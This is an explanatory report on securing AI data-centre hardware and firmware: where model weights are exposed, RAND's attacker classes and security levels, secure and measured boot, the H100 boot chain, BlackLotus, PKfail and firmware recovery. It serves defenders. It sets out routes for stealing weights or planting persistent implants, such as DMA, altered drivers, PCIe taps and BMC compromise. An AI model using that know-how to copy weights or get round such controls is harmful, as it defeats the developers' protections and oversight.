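# Securing the Hardware and Software That Run AI Models

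## The machines that run AI models and the ways they are attacked

An AI model runs on computers that do arithmetic on its weights, a large file of numbers that the developer produces by training the model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. The computers are servers built around accelerators, which are chips for this arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Securing these machines means controlling who can read the weights, who can change them or the software around them, and who can stop the servers from working.

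Weights are worth stealing because they cost far more to make than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Many safeguards against misuse are part of the weights, and according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), someone with a copy could also remove them and pass the unrestricted model on.

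### One server, from the chips up

An AI server typically holds several accelerators, often eight. Each has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in the same package as the chip. The weights stay there during computation because the accelerator has to read them again for each new token and ordinary memory is too slow. Direct links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect the accelerators so several can share a model too large for one.

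The rest of the server, called the host, consists of a CPU, its memory and an operating system. The host prepares work and passes it to the accelerators over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a CPU and its devices. Devices on that connection can also read and write memory without going through the CPU, which is called direct memory access (DMA). DMA saves time, but a compromised device can use it to read memory unrelated to its job. A hardware unit called the IOMMU restricts which memory each device can access.

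Most such servers contain other small computers that their users never see. The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators manage the server remotely. It can turn the server on and off, install firmware and change how the machine starts, and it works independently of the host's operating system. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists leaked credentials, insecure remote interfaces and attacks that move from the BMC to the host among the BMC's known weaknesses (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). Many servers also have a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system, which can handle networking and storage for the host.

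All of these components start from firmware, low-level software stored on the component itself. The host's main firmware, which usually follows a standard called UEFI, initialises the hardware and then loads the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres, because firmware runs with high privileges and at a level that most security software cannot reach.

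A hypervisor may run above the firmware, dividing the server into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Drivers connect the operating system to the accelerators. Operators usually package programs in containers, which carry their own libraries but share the kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let a malicious program escape its container. At the top, the serving program loads the weights, receives prompts and returns answers.

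An attacker who controls a lower layer usually controls everything above it, while one who starts at the top needs another flaw to take over the layers below. The top is easier to reach, however. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes serving programs that operators have left open to the network without authentication. Anyone who finds one can use the accelerators and may be able to copy or corrupt the model. Some workflow tools also let them run code on the host. Operators can fix these cases with ordinary access control.

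### How AI data centres differ from older supercomputers

Much of the design of these installations comes from the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations. In Guo and Tomlinson's comparison, both have a computing zone, a data storage zone, an access zone facing the outside world and a management zone for administrators, but they differ in what each zone contains and how exposed it is.

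In the computing zone, AI data centres have many more accelerators and connect tens of thousands of them over fast networks. These networks use remote DMA, which lets one machine read or write another's memory directly. At this scale hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly, so training programs frequently save checkpoints they can resume from. Each checkpoint that contains the weights is another copy to protect. AI workloads also use shorter numbers than scientific simulations, which generally need 32 or 64 bits for each number. AI accelerators have moved to 16 bits and increasingly to 8.

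The access zone has changed more. A supercomputer's access zone provides shells, web portals and file transfer to users and administrators. An AI data centre adds a gateway that routes requests from outside applications to models, and it also exchanges data with external systems, so there is more to log and inspect in the management zone. Kubernetes, which places and runs containers across many machines, is increasingly common alongside the job schedulers used in scientific computing.

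Sharing also creates what Guo and Tomlinson describe as a three-way dilemma of trust. Customers want their data kept from the operator, the model's owner wants the weights kept from both, and the operator has to guard against code that customers bring in. Several customers may use parts of one accelerator, and if nobody clears its memory between jobs, the next customer may find remnants of the last one's data. The NIST draft, on which public comment closed on 25 September 2026, covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling to separate work.

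### Where the weights are unencrypted

The move to shorter numbers affects how much data a thief has to carry. For a model with one trillion parameters (individual weights) at 8 bits each:

10¹² parameters × 8 bits = 8 × 10¹² bits = 10¹² bytes, or about 1 terabyte (TB).

At 16 bits the same model takes 2 TB. Even at 8 bits, the weights alone would fill more than five accelerators with 192 GB of HBM each. RAND assumes that files of this size make theft easier to notice and prevent. That is reasonable only where somebody monitors or limits the connections, because a link carrying 100 gigabits a second could move the 1 TB 8-bit version in 80 seconds.

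To serve the model, the operator's software reads the file from storage, sends it over the internal network, loads it into host memory and copies it across PCIe into HBM. Some systems skip host memory. The table shows the usual state of the weights at each point when the system does not use confidential computing, a set of hardware protections for data in use.

| Place | Usual state | Who might read the weights there |
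|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted, if the operator follows common practice | Anyone with the decryption key |
| Network to the server | Encrypted on well-run systems | Anyone on the link, if it is unencrypted |
| Host memory | Unencrypted | The operating system, the hypervisor, a device with DMA |
| PCIe | Unencrypted | Someone who attaches hardware to the connection |
| HBM | Unencrypted | Privileged driver software, accelerator firmware |
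| Links between accelerators | Usually unencrypted | Someone who controls or taps the link |

Disk encryption therefore protects against the theft of a disk but does little against an attacker who controls the running host. *CloakLM* (2026) describes several ways an attacker could obtain raw weights from HBM or the network. The attacker could compromise a virtual machine or neighbouring server on the same infrastructure, or use altered driver software, which in earlier research was enough to copy HBM at high speed without running any code on the victim's host. An attacker with physical access could instead tap PCIe, below all the software. Raw bytes are useful to the thief because machine-learning software keeps weights in large continuous blocks whose layout reveals much of the model's structure.

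### Theft, tampering, sabotage and persistence

Stealing a model means copying its weights. In March 2023 the press reported that Meta's LLaMA model had leaked online, and in January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. RAND counts at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, as the irreversible loss of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Public accounts trace the leaks to people who already had copies, so better server hardware might not have prevented either.

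Tampering means changing the weights or the code around them. In December 2022 an attacker planted a malicious package called torchtriton among the dependencies of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The attacker needed no prior access to the victims' machines, because their own installation tools fetched the package without properly checking where it came from.

Sabotage means destroying data or stopping work. The NotPetya malware of 2017 wiped computers at many organisations, and RAND cites an estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. A much smaller attack could disrupt a large AI training run. Guo and Tomlinson point out that the failure of one server can set off a cascade that halts weeks of training.

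Persistence means staying in a machine after it restarts or its operating system is reinstalled, usually to steal or tamper later. A persistent implant must be stored somewhere that reinstallation does not overwrite, such as the flash memory that holds UEFI firmware. Guo and Tomlinson consider this feasible for an attacker who has taken over the BMC or who rents a whole server and so has full access to it. A later customer could then inherit the implant. In 2018 the security company ESET reported one such implant, LoJax, on a victim's computer outside the AI industry. Replacing the hard disk did not remove it.

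### Hashes, signatures, encryption and roots of trust

Tampering is the easiest of these harms to detect with cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces a 1 TB weight file to 32 bytes. If even one bit of the file changes, the hash is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who recorded the correct hash in advance can therefore detect tampering by hashing the file again and comparing the two values. An installer that had the hash of the genuine torchtriton package would have rejected the malicious one. The method fails if the attacker can also replace the recorded hash.

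A digital signature ties a file to its maker, so users do not have to obtain every hash separately. The maker keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Signing software hashes the file and combines the hash with the private key to compute the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that signature against the file, but cannot use the key to create a valid signature for a different file. Manufacturers sign firmware this way. A valid signature shows who approved the code, but the code may still be unsafe. For example, old firmware with a known flaw still carries a valid signature. Anyone who steals the private key can also sign malicious code.

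Encryption hides the contents of a file. Symmetric encryption, such as the AES standard, uses one secret key to scramble the data and to recover it, and is fast enough for terabytes. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. Public-key methods are slow, so systems generally use them to deliver or agree on a symmetric key, then encrypt the bulk of the data with that key. Encryption alone does not reliably reveal changes to the scrambled data, so modern systems add an authentication tag, a short value that only someone with the key can compute, and reject data whose tag does not match.

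Encryption lets the defender guard a key of perhaps 32 bytes instead of a terabyte of weights. But the accelerator needs the unencrypted weights for its arithmetic, so some component must hold the key and decrypt them. If an attacker controls that component, encryption no longer protects the weights.

Signatures have a similar problem. Firmware can verify the operating system before starting it, but the firmware may be malicious, and so may whatever verified the firmware. The series of checks has to start with something that nothing else checks, called the root of trust. This is the hardware and unchangeable code that every later check assumes to be correct. It is often a small program in read-only memory, together with a public key, or the hash of one, fixed in the chip. The manufacturer cannot rewrite that program, so a flaw in it can last as long as the chip.

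The root of trust is part of the trusted computing base, the set of all components that must work correctly for a protection to hold. On an ordinary AI server, keeping the weights secret depends on components including the host firmware, hypervisor, kernel and drivers. *AI Security Priorities* discusses a dedicated hardware module for weights that would have no kernel, hypervisor or drivers, leaving far less code for an attacker to exploit.

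### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much protection a developer needs depends on who is attacking. For a 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a distinct technique that brings an attacker closer to stealing a model's weights.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that nobody has updated |
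| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving an employee to obtain a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading a machine's stray electromagnetic signals |
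| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising equipment before delivery |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or extorting staff |

A strong defence in one category does not make up for a gap in another. Perfect firmware, for instance, would not stop an employee with permission to copy the weights from taking a bribe.

RAND also defined five classes of attacker by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and a security level to withstand each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its definitions of the attackers. The figures describe roughly the largest operation in each class.

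| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely to stop amateur attempts |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely to stop most opportunistic professional efforts |
| OC3: criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million | SL3: likely to stop criminal groups or insiders |
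| OC4: leading state-backed groups, in standard operations | 100 people, one year | $10 million | SL4: likely to stop most such operations |
| OC5: the most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly stop most such operations |

RAND groups insiders with criminal groups in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The grouping is awkward because a disgruntled researcher has much less money and expertise than a criminal group but may already have access to sensitive systems. State attackers have advantages besides money, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

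The experts rated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it blocks, then adjusted the results with the experts. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

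RAND's scheme covers the theft of weights but not attacks such as poisoned training data, so a high level does not guarantee protection against tampering or sabotage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since applied the method to the techniques behind models, listing 44 attack vectors. They call RAND's original levels WSL1 to WSL5.

The levels also rest on expert judgement, and nobody has measured how often systems at each level resist a real attack. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since begun to draft a standard for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

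## How secure boot checks code before it runs

A signature on firmware protects a server only if something checks it before the firmware runs. Secure boot does this check at startup. Each stage of the boot process verifies the next stage's signature and runs that stage only if the signature is valid, which creates a chain of trust. Secure boot protects mainly against tampering and persistent implants, because changed code no longer matches its signature.

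### From read-only memory to the operating system

Details vary between processors, but a common design works like this:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program from its read-only memory.
2. That program loads the first piece of firmware from flash memory, along with a public key and a signature.
3. It hashes the public key and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses, microscopic elements that the manufacturer sets once and nobody can set back. A match shows that the key is the right one.
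4. It uses the key to verify the firmware's signature, then runs the firmware.
5. The firmware verifies the boot loader, the program that finds and loads the operating system. The boot loader verifies the kernel, and the kernel verifies its drivers.

Storing a hash of the public key takes fewer fuses than storing the key itself. At one bit per fuse, a 3,072-bit RSA public key would need 3,072 fuses, while its SHA-256 hash needs 256.

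The effect of a failed check depends on the component. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a server stops booting if its boot loader is unsigned or was signed with a revoked certificate. A driver that fails its check may stay disabled while the rest of the system continues.

Fuses also make mistakes hard to correct. Intel's Boot Guard checks the host's firmware before it runs, using the hash of a key, stored in fuses. The firmware security company Binarly (2025) found that the share of firmware relying on leaked Boot Guard keys rose sharply around 2023, after leaks from the manufacturers MSI and LCFC, and that some firmware released in 2025 still used leaked keys. Manufacturers cannot easily switch these machines to a new key because the old key's hash is in the hardware, so the machines still accept any firmware signed with the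 leaked key.

### Measured boot records code without blocking it

Secure boot either accepts or rejects the code at each stage, but it does not show which of several validly signed versions ran. Measured boot records which code ran by having each stage hash the next one and store the hash before running it, whether or not the code has a valid signature.

The record usually goes into a platform configuration register (PCR) in a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip on the server board. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the PCRs used during start-up. It can only extend them:

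PCR_new = H(PCR_old || H(component))

H is the hash function and || joins two values end to end. These PCRs reset to a fixed starting value, usually zero, only when the machine restarts, so the final value depends on every component and their order.

Suppose a toy hash function takes a number's remainder after division by 97, and the firmware, boot loader and kernel have the hashes 12, 34 and 56. An attacker then modifies the boot loader, which changes its hash to 35.

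| Stage | Original machine | Machine with the altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| Start | PCR = 00 | PCR = 00 |
| Firmware | H(0012) = 12 | H(0012) = 12 |
| Boot loader | H(1234) = 70 | H(1235) = 71 |
| Kernel | H(7056) = 72 | H(7156) = 75 |

The kernel is identical in both cases, but the final values differ because the earlier change carries through. The final value also depends on the order of recording, so recording the original kernel before the original boot loader would give 19.

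The altered boot loader cannot prevent its own measurement, because the firmware recorded its hash before running it. It can still record a false hash for the kernel. In the toy version, recording 53 instead of 56 brings the PCR to H(7153) = 72, the expected value. SHA-256 makes finding such a number impractical.

Measured boot, like secure boot, depends on the first code to run. If that code is malicious, it can record the hashes of genuine components and run others. The record is also useless until somebody compares it with known good values, which operators usually do from another machine through attestation. Every legitimate update changes the PCR, so operators have to keep those values current. Many servers use both methods, so that secure boot rejects unsigned code and measured boot records which signed versions ran.

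### UEFI Secure Boot on the host

On most servers, the host checks the boot loader according to the UEFI Secure Boot standard. The firmware keeps its rules in four stores, which Microsoft (2025) describes in *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*.

| Store | Contents | What the private key's holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One key, typically the hardware manufacturer's | Change the KEK |
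| Key enrolment key (KEK) | Keys of Microsoft and often of the manufacturer | Update the db and dbx |
| Allowed list (db) | Certificates and hashes of trusted code | Sign code that the firmware will run |
| Revoked list (dbx) | Certificates and hashes of code that must not run | Nothing: an entry only blocks |

Before running a file, the firmware looks for its hash or signer in the dbx. If it finds a match, it blocks the file, even if the file also has a match in the db. Otherwise, it runs the file only if there is a match in the db. The firmware applies this rule to boot loaders, other UEFI programs and option ROMs, which are small programs on add-in cards. It runs option ROMs while it sets up the hardware.

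Most AI servers run Linux, but many depend on Microsoft's keys. Server manufacturers preload Microsoft's certificates, and common Linux distributions have Microsoft sign a small first-stage boot loader. That loader contains the distribution's own key and uses it to verify the next stage.

Secure Boot can't protect against an attacker who replaces the UEFI firmware, because that firmware contains the code that consults the four stores. The server therefore needs an earlier check, such as Boot Guard. Administrators can also turn Secure Boot off in the firmware settings, and on many servers an attacker who has taken over the BMC can do the same.

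### How an Nvidia H100 starts

The host's checks do not cover the processors inside an accelerator, which have their own firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and their Blackwell successors are designed to run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, with hardware that prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset. They do not give the order in which the GPU's internal processors start.

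Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) inferred the order in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They modified the open-source part of Nvidia's driver on a server with eight H100s, recorded the messages the driver sent to a GPU, and compared them with Nvidia's patents, talks and forum posts. They could not observe what happened inside the chip because the GPU's firmware is closed.

According to one reconstruction of the boot process, an external root of trust starts first on boards that have one. This separate Microchip controller, the CEC1736, verifies the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) inside the GPU. The FSP's own read-only code then verifies the same firmware again. In the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, an Nvidia engineer explained the duplication by saying that the external controller manages the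 flash memory and its updates, so it makes sense for it to verify the contents too.

The GPU System Processor (GSP), which initialises the GPU and manages its resources, boots next. Its firmware comes with the host's driver, which makes updates easier, but the files first sit in ordinary host memory. The driver sends the FSP the address of a small program, the first mutable code (FMC), along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP copies the FMC and verifies the copy, so an attacker who controls the host cannot swap the program between the check and its use. The FMC then copies the main GSP firmware into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it.

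The last processor in the sequence is SEC2, which decrypts and verifies data when the GPU runs in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues have much less evidence for this step.

| Step on the H100 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| External controller and FSP both verify the FSP's firmware | The Nvidia engineer's forum posts |
| FSP verifies the FMC, which verifies the main GSP firmware | Driver code and recorded messages, consistent with Linux documentation |
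| GSP starts SEC2 | The forum posts, which give the order only "roughly" |
| GSP verifies a signature on SEC2's firmware | Inference |

The earlier version of the work, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), labelled the signature check on SEC2 as speculation and said it was unknown how Nvidia installs and updates SEC2's firmware. Nvidia's sources also disagree about which processor sets up confidential mode and signs attestation reports. A 2023 talk named the FSP, while the patents named SEC2. Gu and colleagues considered the difference harmless because users have to trust both processors anyway.

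The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the FSP as starting from unchangeable code at power-on, independently of the host's CPU, and finishing its own secure boot before the Linux driver loads. The driver's message to the FSP contains a SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature. Because the host supplies the public key, the signature check is sound only if the FSP can recognise Nvidia's key by some other means, such as a hash stored in fuses. The documentation does not describe that step.

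### What appears to change with Blackwell

SEC2's role has changed between generations. On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, the chain started with SEC2, which ran from read-only code and loaded a second program. That program loaded the GSP firmware, and the driver managed several stages of the process. Hopper replaced this with a single exchange between the driver and the FSP.

The evidence for Blackwell conflicts. Gu and colleagues found code in Nvidia's driver that suggests SEC2 can again start the GSP, and they suspected that Nvidia was moving early security functions into SEC2. But Linux kernel documentation describes the same FSP sequence for Hopper and Blackwell, in which SEC2 plays no part. Nvidia engineer John Hubbard also wrote in a change to the Linux driver, *Hopper/Blackwell: integrate FSP boot path into boot()* (Hubbard, 2026), that both generations use the FSP "rather than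 SEC2". In a later change, he assigned version 1 of the exchange with the FSP to Hopper and version 2 to Blackwell.

Both accounts may be right, but about different chips. The forum thread *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize* includes a user's error log from a small Nvidia desktop computer with a Blackwell GPU. The driver had failed while waiting for SEC2's secure boot. Nvidia may therefore use SEC2 on this chip and the FSP on its data centre models, but one log and some driver code are weak evidence. An analysis of the H100 may not hold for a newer GPU.

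### Signed code with a known flaw: BlackLotus

All these chains accept any code with a valid signature that nobody has revoked. BlackLotus, which its makers advertised on hacking forums, exploited this on Windows machines. It is a bootkit, malware that loads before the operating system.

ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) confirmed that the BlackLotus bootkit could bypass Secure Boot through the flaw CVE-2022-21894. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022 by issuing corrected files, but the old files still had valid signatures and, more than a year later, had still not been added to the dbx. ESET found that BlackLotus worked even on fully patched machines because it brought its own copies of the old files. The attacker needed enough control of the operating system to change the files used at start-up. Once loaded, the bootkit could disable protections including BitLocker, which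 encrypts the disk.

Installing the corrected file was therefore not enough, because the vulnerable versions also had to be added to the dbx. This can stop a machine from starting, since the firmware will refuse to run a revoked boot loader that is still on the computer, a backup or a recovery disk. The sellers of BlackLotus claimed that revocation was impossible because the flaw affected hundreds of boot loaders still in use. ESET confirmed only that the files were not in the latest dbx at the time. An operator with a uniform fleet can manage the risk by replacing the boot loader everywhere, testing the recovery disks and only then installing the new dbx. Rollback protection deals with vulnerable older versions of firmware by refusing them.

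BlackLotus was built for Windows, so it did not directly threaten Linux servers. But any signed Linux boot loader with a similar flaw would need to be revoked in the same way.

### Test keys in finished products: PKfail

PKfail affected the platform key at the top of UEFI's hierarchy. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to computer manufacturers, generated test keys for development. Manufacturers should have replaced them before selling their products. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reported that hundreds of products, including machines with x86 and Arm processors, still had an AMI test key. Binarly first noticed the problem because the platform key on some devices contained the words "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK".

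The private half of one key had also leaked, and TechSpot reports that it appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2022. According to Techzine, an attacker needed both that private key and privileged access to the machine. With both, the attacker could add a new KEK, use it to approve malicious code in the db, and remove entries from the dbx. Secure Boot would still appear to be on and working. Measured boot could reveal the change, however, because UEFI firmware normally records the contents of these stores in a PCR.

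The remedy is to replace the platform key. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, advised installing the manufacturer's latest firmware and pointed to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test key. This is easier than recovering from a leaked Boot Guard key, because the platform key is stored in rewritable memory. Techzine notes that a vulnerability entry for untrusted AMI test keys had existed since 2016. Operators can check new servers for such keys before putting them into service.

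### The expiry of Microsoft's 2011 certificates

Revocation also depends on certificates that expire. Windows machines have carried the same Microsoft certificates since Secure Boot arrived with Windows 8, and Microsoft gives these expiry dates for them.

| 2011 certificate | Expiry in 2026 | What it signs | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | 24 June | Updates to the db and dbx | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 |
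| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | 27 June | Other companies' boot loaders, UEFI programs and option ROMs | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 and Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | 19 October | The Windows boot loader | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a machine without the new certificates still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates, but it can no longer receive fixes for the Windows boot manager or updates to the db and dbx. If researchers find another flaw like the one BlackLotus used, Microsoft will be unable to revoke the vulnerable files on that machine. The danger grows slowly and is easy to miss because nothing visibly fails on the expiry date.

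Microsoft updates most personal Windows devices automatically, but Petri's *Expired Secure Boot Certificates Will Put Windows Server Environments at Risk* (2026) warned that administrators have to update affected servers manually. Some machines also need new firmware from their manufacturer, which may no longer provide it for older models. Microsoft advises against turning Secure Boot off to avoid the problem, since that also removes the existing protection.

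For Linux servers, the most relevant certificate is Microsoft UEFI CA 2011, which covers their first boot loader and the option ROMs on their cards. Its replacement is split into one certificate for boot loaders and another for option ROMs, so an operator can trust the option ROMs on accelerators and network cards without trusting every boot loader that Microsoft signs for other companies.

### After a signed program has started

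Secure boot checks code when the machine loads it and normally does not check it again. Suppose a signed serving program has a flaw that lets a specially written request run an attacker's commands. The attack does not change the program's file, so its signature remains valid, and the PCRs keep their values from start-up. The attacker can read whatever the program can read, which usually includes the weights. Restarting the server removes malicious code that exists only in memory, but the flaw remains and the attacker can use it again.

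The chain of checks may not include the program that serves the model. UEFI Secure Boot usually leads to checks on the kernel and its drivers, but it doesn't check containers, scripts or weight files. Linux can extend the checks to ordinary programs or whole disk images if the operator sets this up. Even then, a permitted program such as a Python interpreter can run an unsigned script.

Secure boot has the same limit inside the GPU. Locking the firmware until the next reset prevents an attacker from replacing it but does not fix its bugs. As Gu and colleagues noted in 2025, secure boot cannot guarantee that signed firmware is free of vulnerabilities or that its maker has not since revoked it. It also checks the GPU's firmware but not the programs that the host later sends to the GPU.

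Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5, accelerators that hold protected weights would run only code that the organisation had tested and signed. They note that Blackwell doesn't meet the draft's requirements, because verifying code on it depends on a protected environment in the host's CPU and not on the accelerator alone. Even if every program were signed, an attacker could combine several permitted operations to get data out, which they call a composition attack. As possible defences, they suggest having the accelerator's firmware verify the sequence of tasks, or restricting the accelerator to a few large programs that the organisation has checked both separately and in combination.

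## Read-only firmware, signed updates and recovery

Secure boot can stop altered firmware from running, but it does not prevent the alteration or repair the firmware. A server that detects an implant and halts stays out of service until somebody restores it. Firmware therefore also needs protection in storage, a safe way to update it and a way to recover a good copy.

### From unchangeable code to signed updates

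The strength of the protection depends on where the code is and who can change it.

| Storage | Who can change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | Nobody, after manufacture | A flaw lasts as long as the chip |
| Fuses | Authorised code can set more fuses, but nothing can reset them | Mistakes are permanent and the supply is limited |
| Write-protected flash | Whoever can switch the protection off | The protection may be off or badly configured |
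| Flash open only to signed updates | Whoever can produce an update that passes the check | A faulty check, a stolen key or an old signed version |

Manufacturers build the contents of mask ROM into the chip's circuitry. Software cannot change them, so an implant cannot hide there, but the manufacturer cannot patch them either. In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, a flaw in the read-only start-up code of several generations of Apple phone chips. Apple could fix it only in new chips, although an attacker had to connect a cable to the phone to exploit it, and malicious code loaded this way did not survive a restart. Chip designers usually keep the ROM small to reduce the chance of mistakes, and put the rest of the firmware in flash.

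An ordinary flash chip carries out any write command it receives. To protect it, the board can hold one of the chip's pins at a fixed voltage, or the firmware can set a lock during start-up that lasts until the next reset. The lock is more convenient because the machine can install updates before setting it, but it works only if the firmware sets it every time the machine starts. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a 2017 draft of Special Publication 800-193, requires the protection to be on permanently or before any code outside the update process runs.

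With signed updates, a component outside the flash chip usually checks the signature and then enables writing to the flash. Some flash chips do part of this themselves. Winbond's *NIST SP800-193 Resiliency* describes the company's secure flash, which has protection logic built into the chip.

### How a safe update works

Arm's *Security Risk Assessment* describes an update as authorised remote code execution, which is what an attacker wants. The update process therefore has to reject malicious code and old code with known flaws. It also has to survive a power cut.

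Suppose a controller's firmware has security version 3, and its manufacturer fixes a serious flaw in security version 4. This number is part of the signed image and rises only when the manufacturer wants to block older versions. The controller stores the lowest version it will accept as a count of fuses, of which three are set. A typical update has five steps:

1. The controller verifies the signature on the new image, using a key it already trusts.
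2. It compares the image's security version with the fuse counter. Version 4 passes because it is at least 3, while version 2 would fail despite its valid signature.
3. It writes the image to a spare slot in flash, leaving the working firmware untouched. A power cut now damages only the spare copy.
4. It restarts from the spare slot on trial, with a watchdog timer running. Secure boot checks the image again.
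5. If the new firmware starts properly, the controller makes that slot the default and sets a fourth fuse. If the timer runs out first, it returns to the old slot.

The controller must not set the fuse until the new version has passed its trial. If it set the fuse earlier, it would reject version 3 and have nothing to fall back on if the trial failed. Until the fuse is set, though, an attacker can reinstall the vulnerable version. After the commit, the old slot holds firmware that the controller no longer accepts, so the controller should copy the new version there as well. A counter with 32 fuses can be increased only 32 times over the life of the chip.

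NIST's draft allows a device to verify a new image in memory before writing it to flash, or to write it to an inactive area first and verify it there. In either case, the device must verify the image before it becomes active.

The manufacturer's signature does not show that the server's owner wants to install the image, so the draft treats the owner's authorisation separately. It also lets someone physically at the machine install firmware without the usual signature check. This exception can rescue a device that no longer accepts updates, but it also allows a dishonest technician to install malicious firmware.

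If a device can replace its trusted key, the manufacturer can recover from the theft of a signing key, but attackers have another target to tamper with. Fixing the trusted key in hardware avoids that risk, but the manufacturer then cannot replace it after a theft, which is the problem with Intel's Boot Guard.

### Protection, detection and recovery under SP 800-193

Earlier guidance focused on the host's main firmware. Regenscheid's *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* set requirements for updating it securely. SP 800-193 extends the protection to every device the machine depends on. According to the draft, a computer may contain tens or hundreds of microcontrollers with their own firmware, including some in power supplies and fans. NIST released the final version in May 2018, organised around the same three functions.

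Protection means that only an authenticated update or an authorised person at the machine can change the firmware. It also covers critical data, which are settings that affect security, such as the UEFI Secure Boot configuration. These settings are harder to protect than code because administrators and operating systems have legitimate reasons to change them. A device can check that a new setting is in the right format, but an attacker's setting may pass that check.

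Detection means checking firmware with a hash or signature before it runs. An attack on the firmware must not also be able to disable the checker or change the values it uses for comparison. The draft also recommends that devices log any corruption and notify an administrator.

Recovery means restoring an authentic firmware image from a local backup or over the network. The draft recommends protecting the backup separately from the running firmware, because an attacker who can change one could otherwise change both. It also warns that restoring the version the attacker exploited may allow the same attack again. Overwriting the flash can destroy evidence, so operators should first save a copy of the altered image where possible. Automatic recovery is faster when an attack hits thousands of servers, while manual recovery gives staff time to investigate.

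Some devices are too simple to do all this and can rely on another device for help. The draft then grades the whole machine by its critical devices, those it needs in order to start and work:

| Grade | What every critical device must do |
|---|---|
| Protected | Resist unauthorised changes, though it may be unable to recover from one |
| Recoverable | Detect corruption and restore a good state |
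| Resilient | Meet all the requirements for protection, detection and recovery |

AMI lists the same three grades in its summary of the standard. A server with excellent UEFI protection may still miss a grade because a single controller, such as its BMC, is weak.

### Separate chips that guard the flash

The host's CPU can check its own firmware, but the BMC often starts first and has its own flash chip. *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations* says many customers add a separate chip as the root of trust because processor microcode has limited reach.

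Such a chip usually starts from its own ROM while it holds the BMC or CPU in reset. It reads the firmware from flash, verifies it and then releases the processor. If the check fails, the chip can restore a backup before anything else runs. Some designs also monitor the connection to the flash while the server runs and block forbidden writes, so malicious software on the host cannot change the protected areas even with full administrator rights.

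Google described its own version, Titan, in 2017. Titan sits between the flash and the component that starts first, so it can inspect the start-up firmware before that component runs. It also gives each server a cryptographic identity. Google designs both the chip and its servers, so it can ensure that every board has the connections Titan needs.

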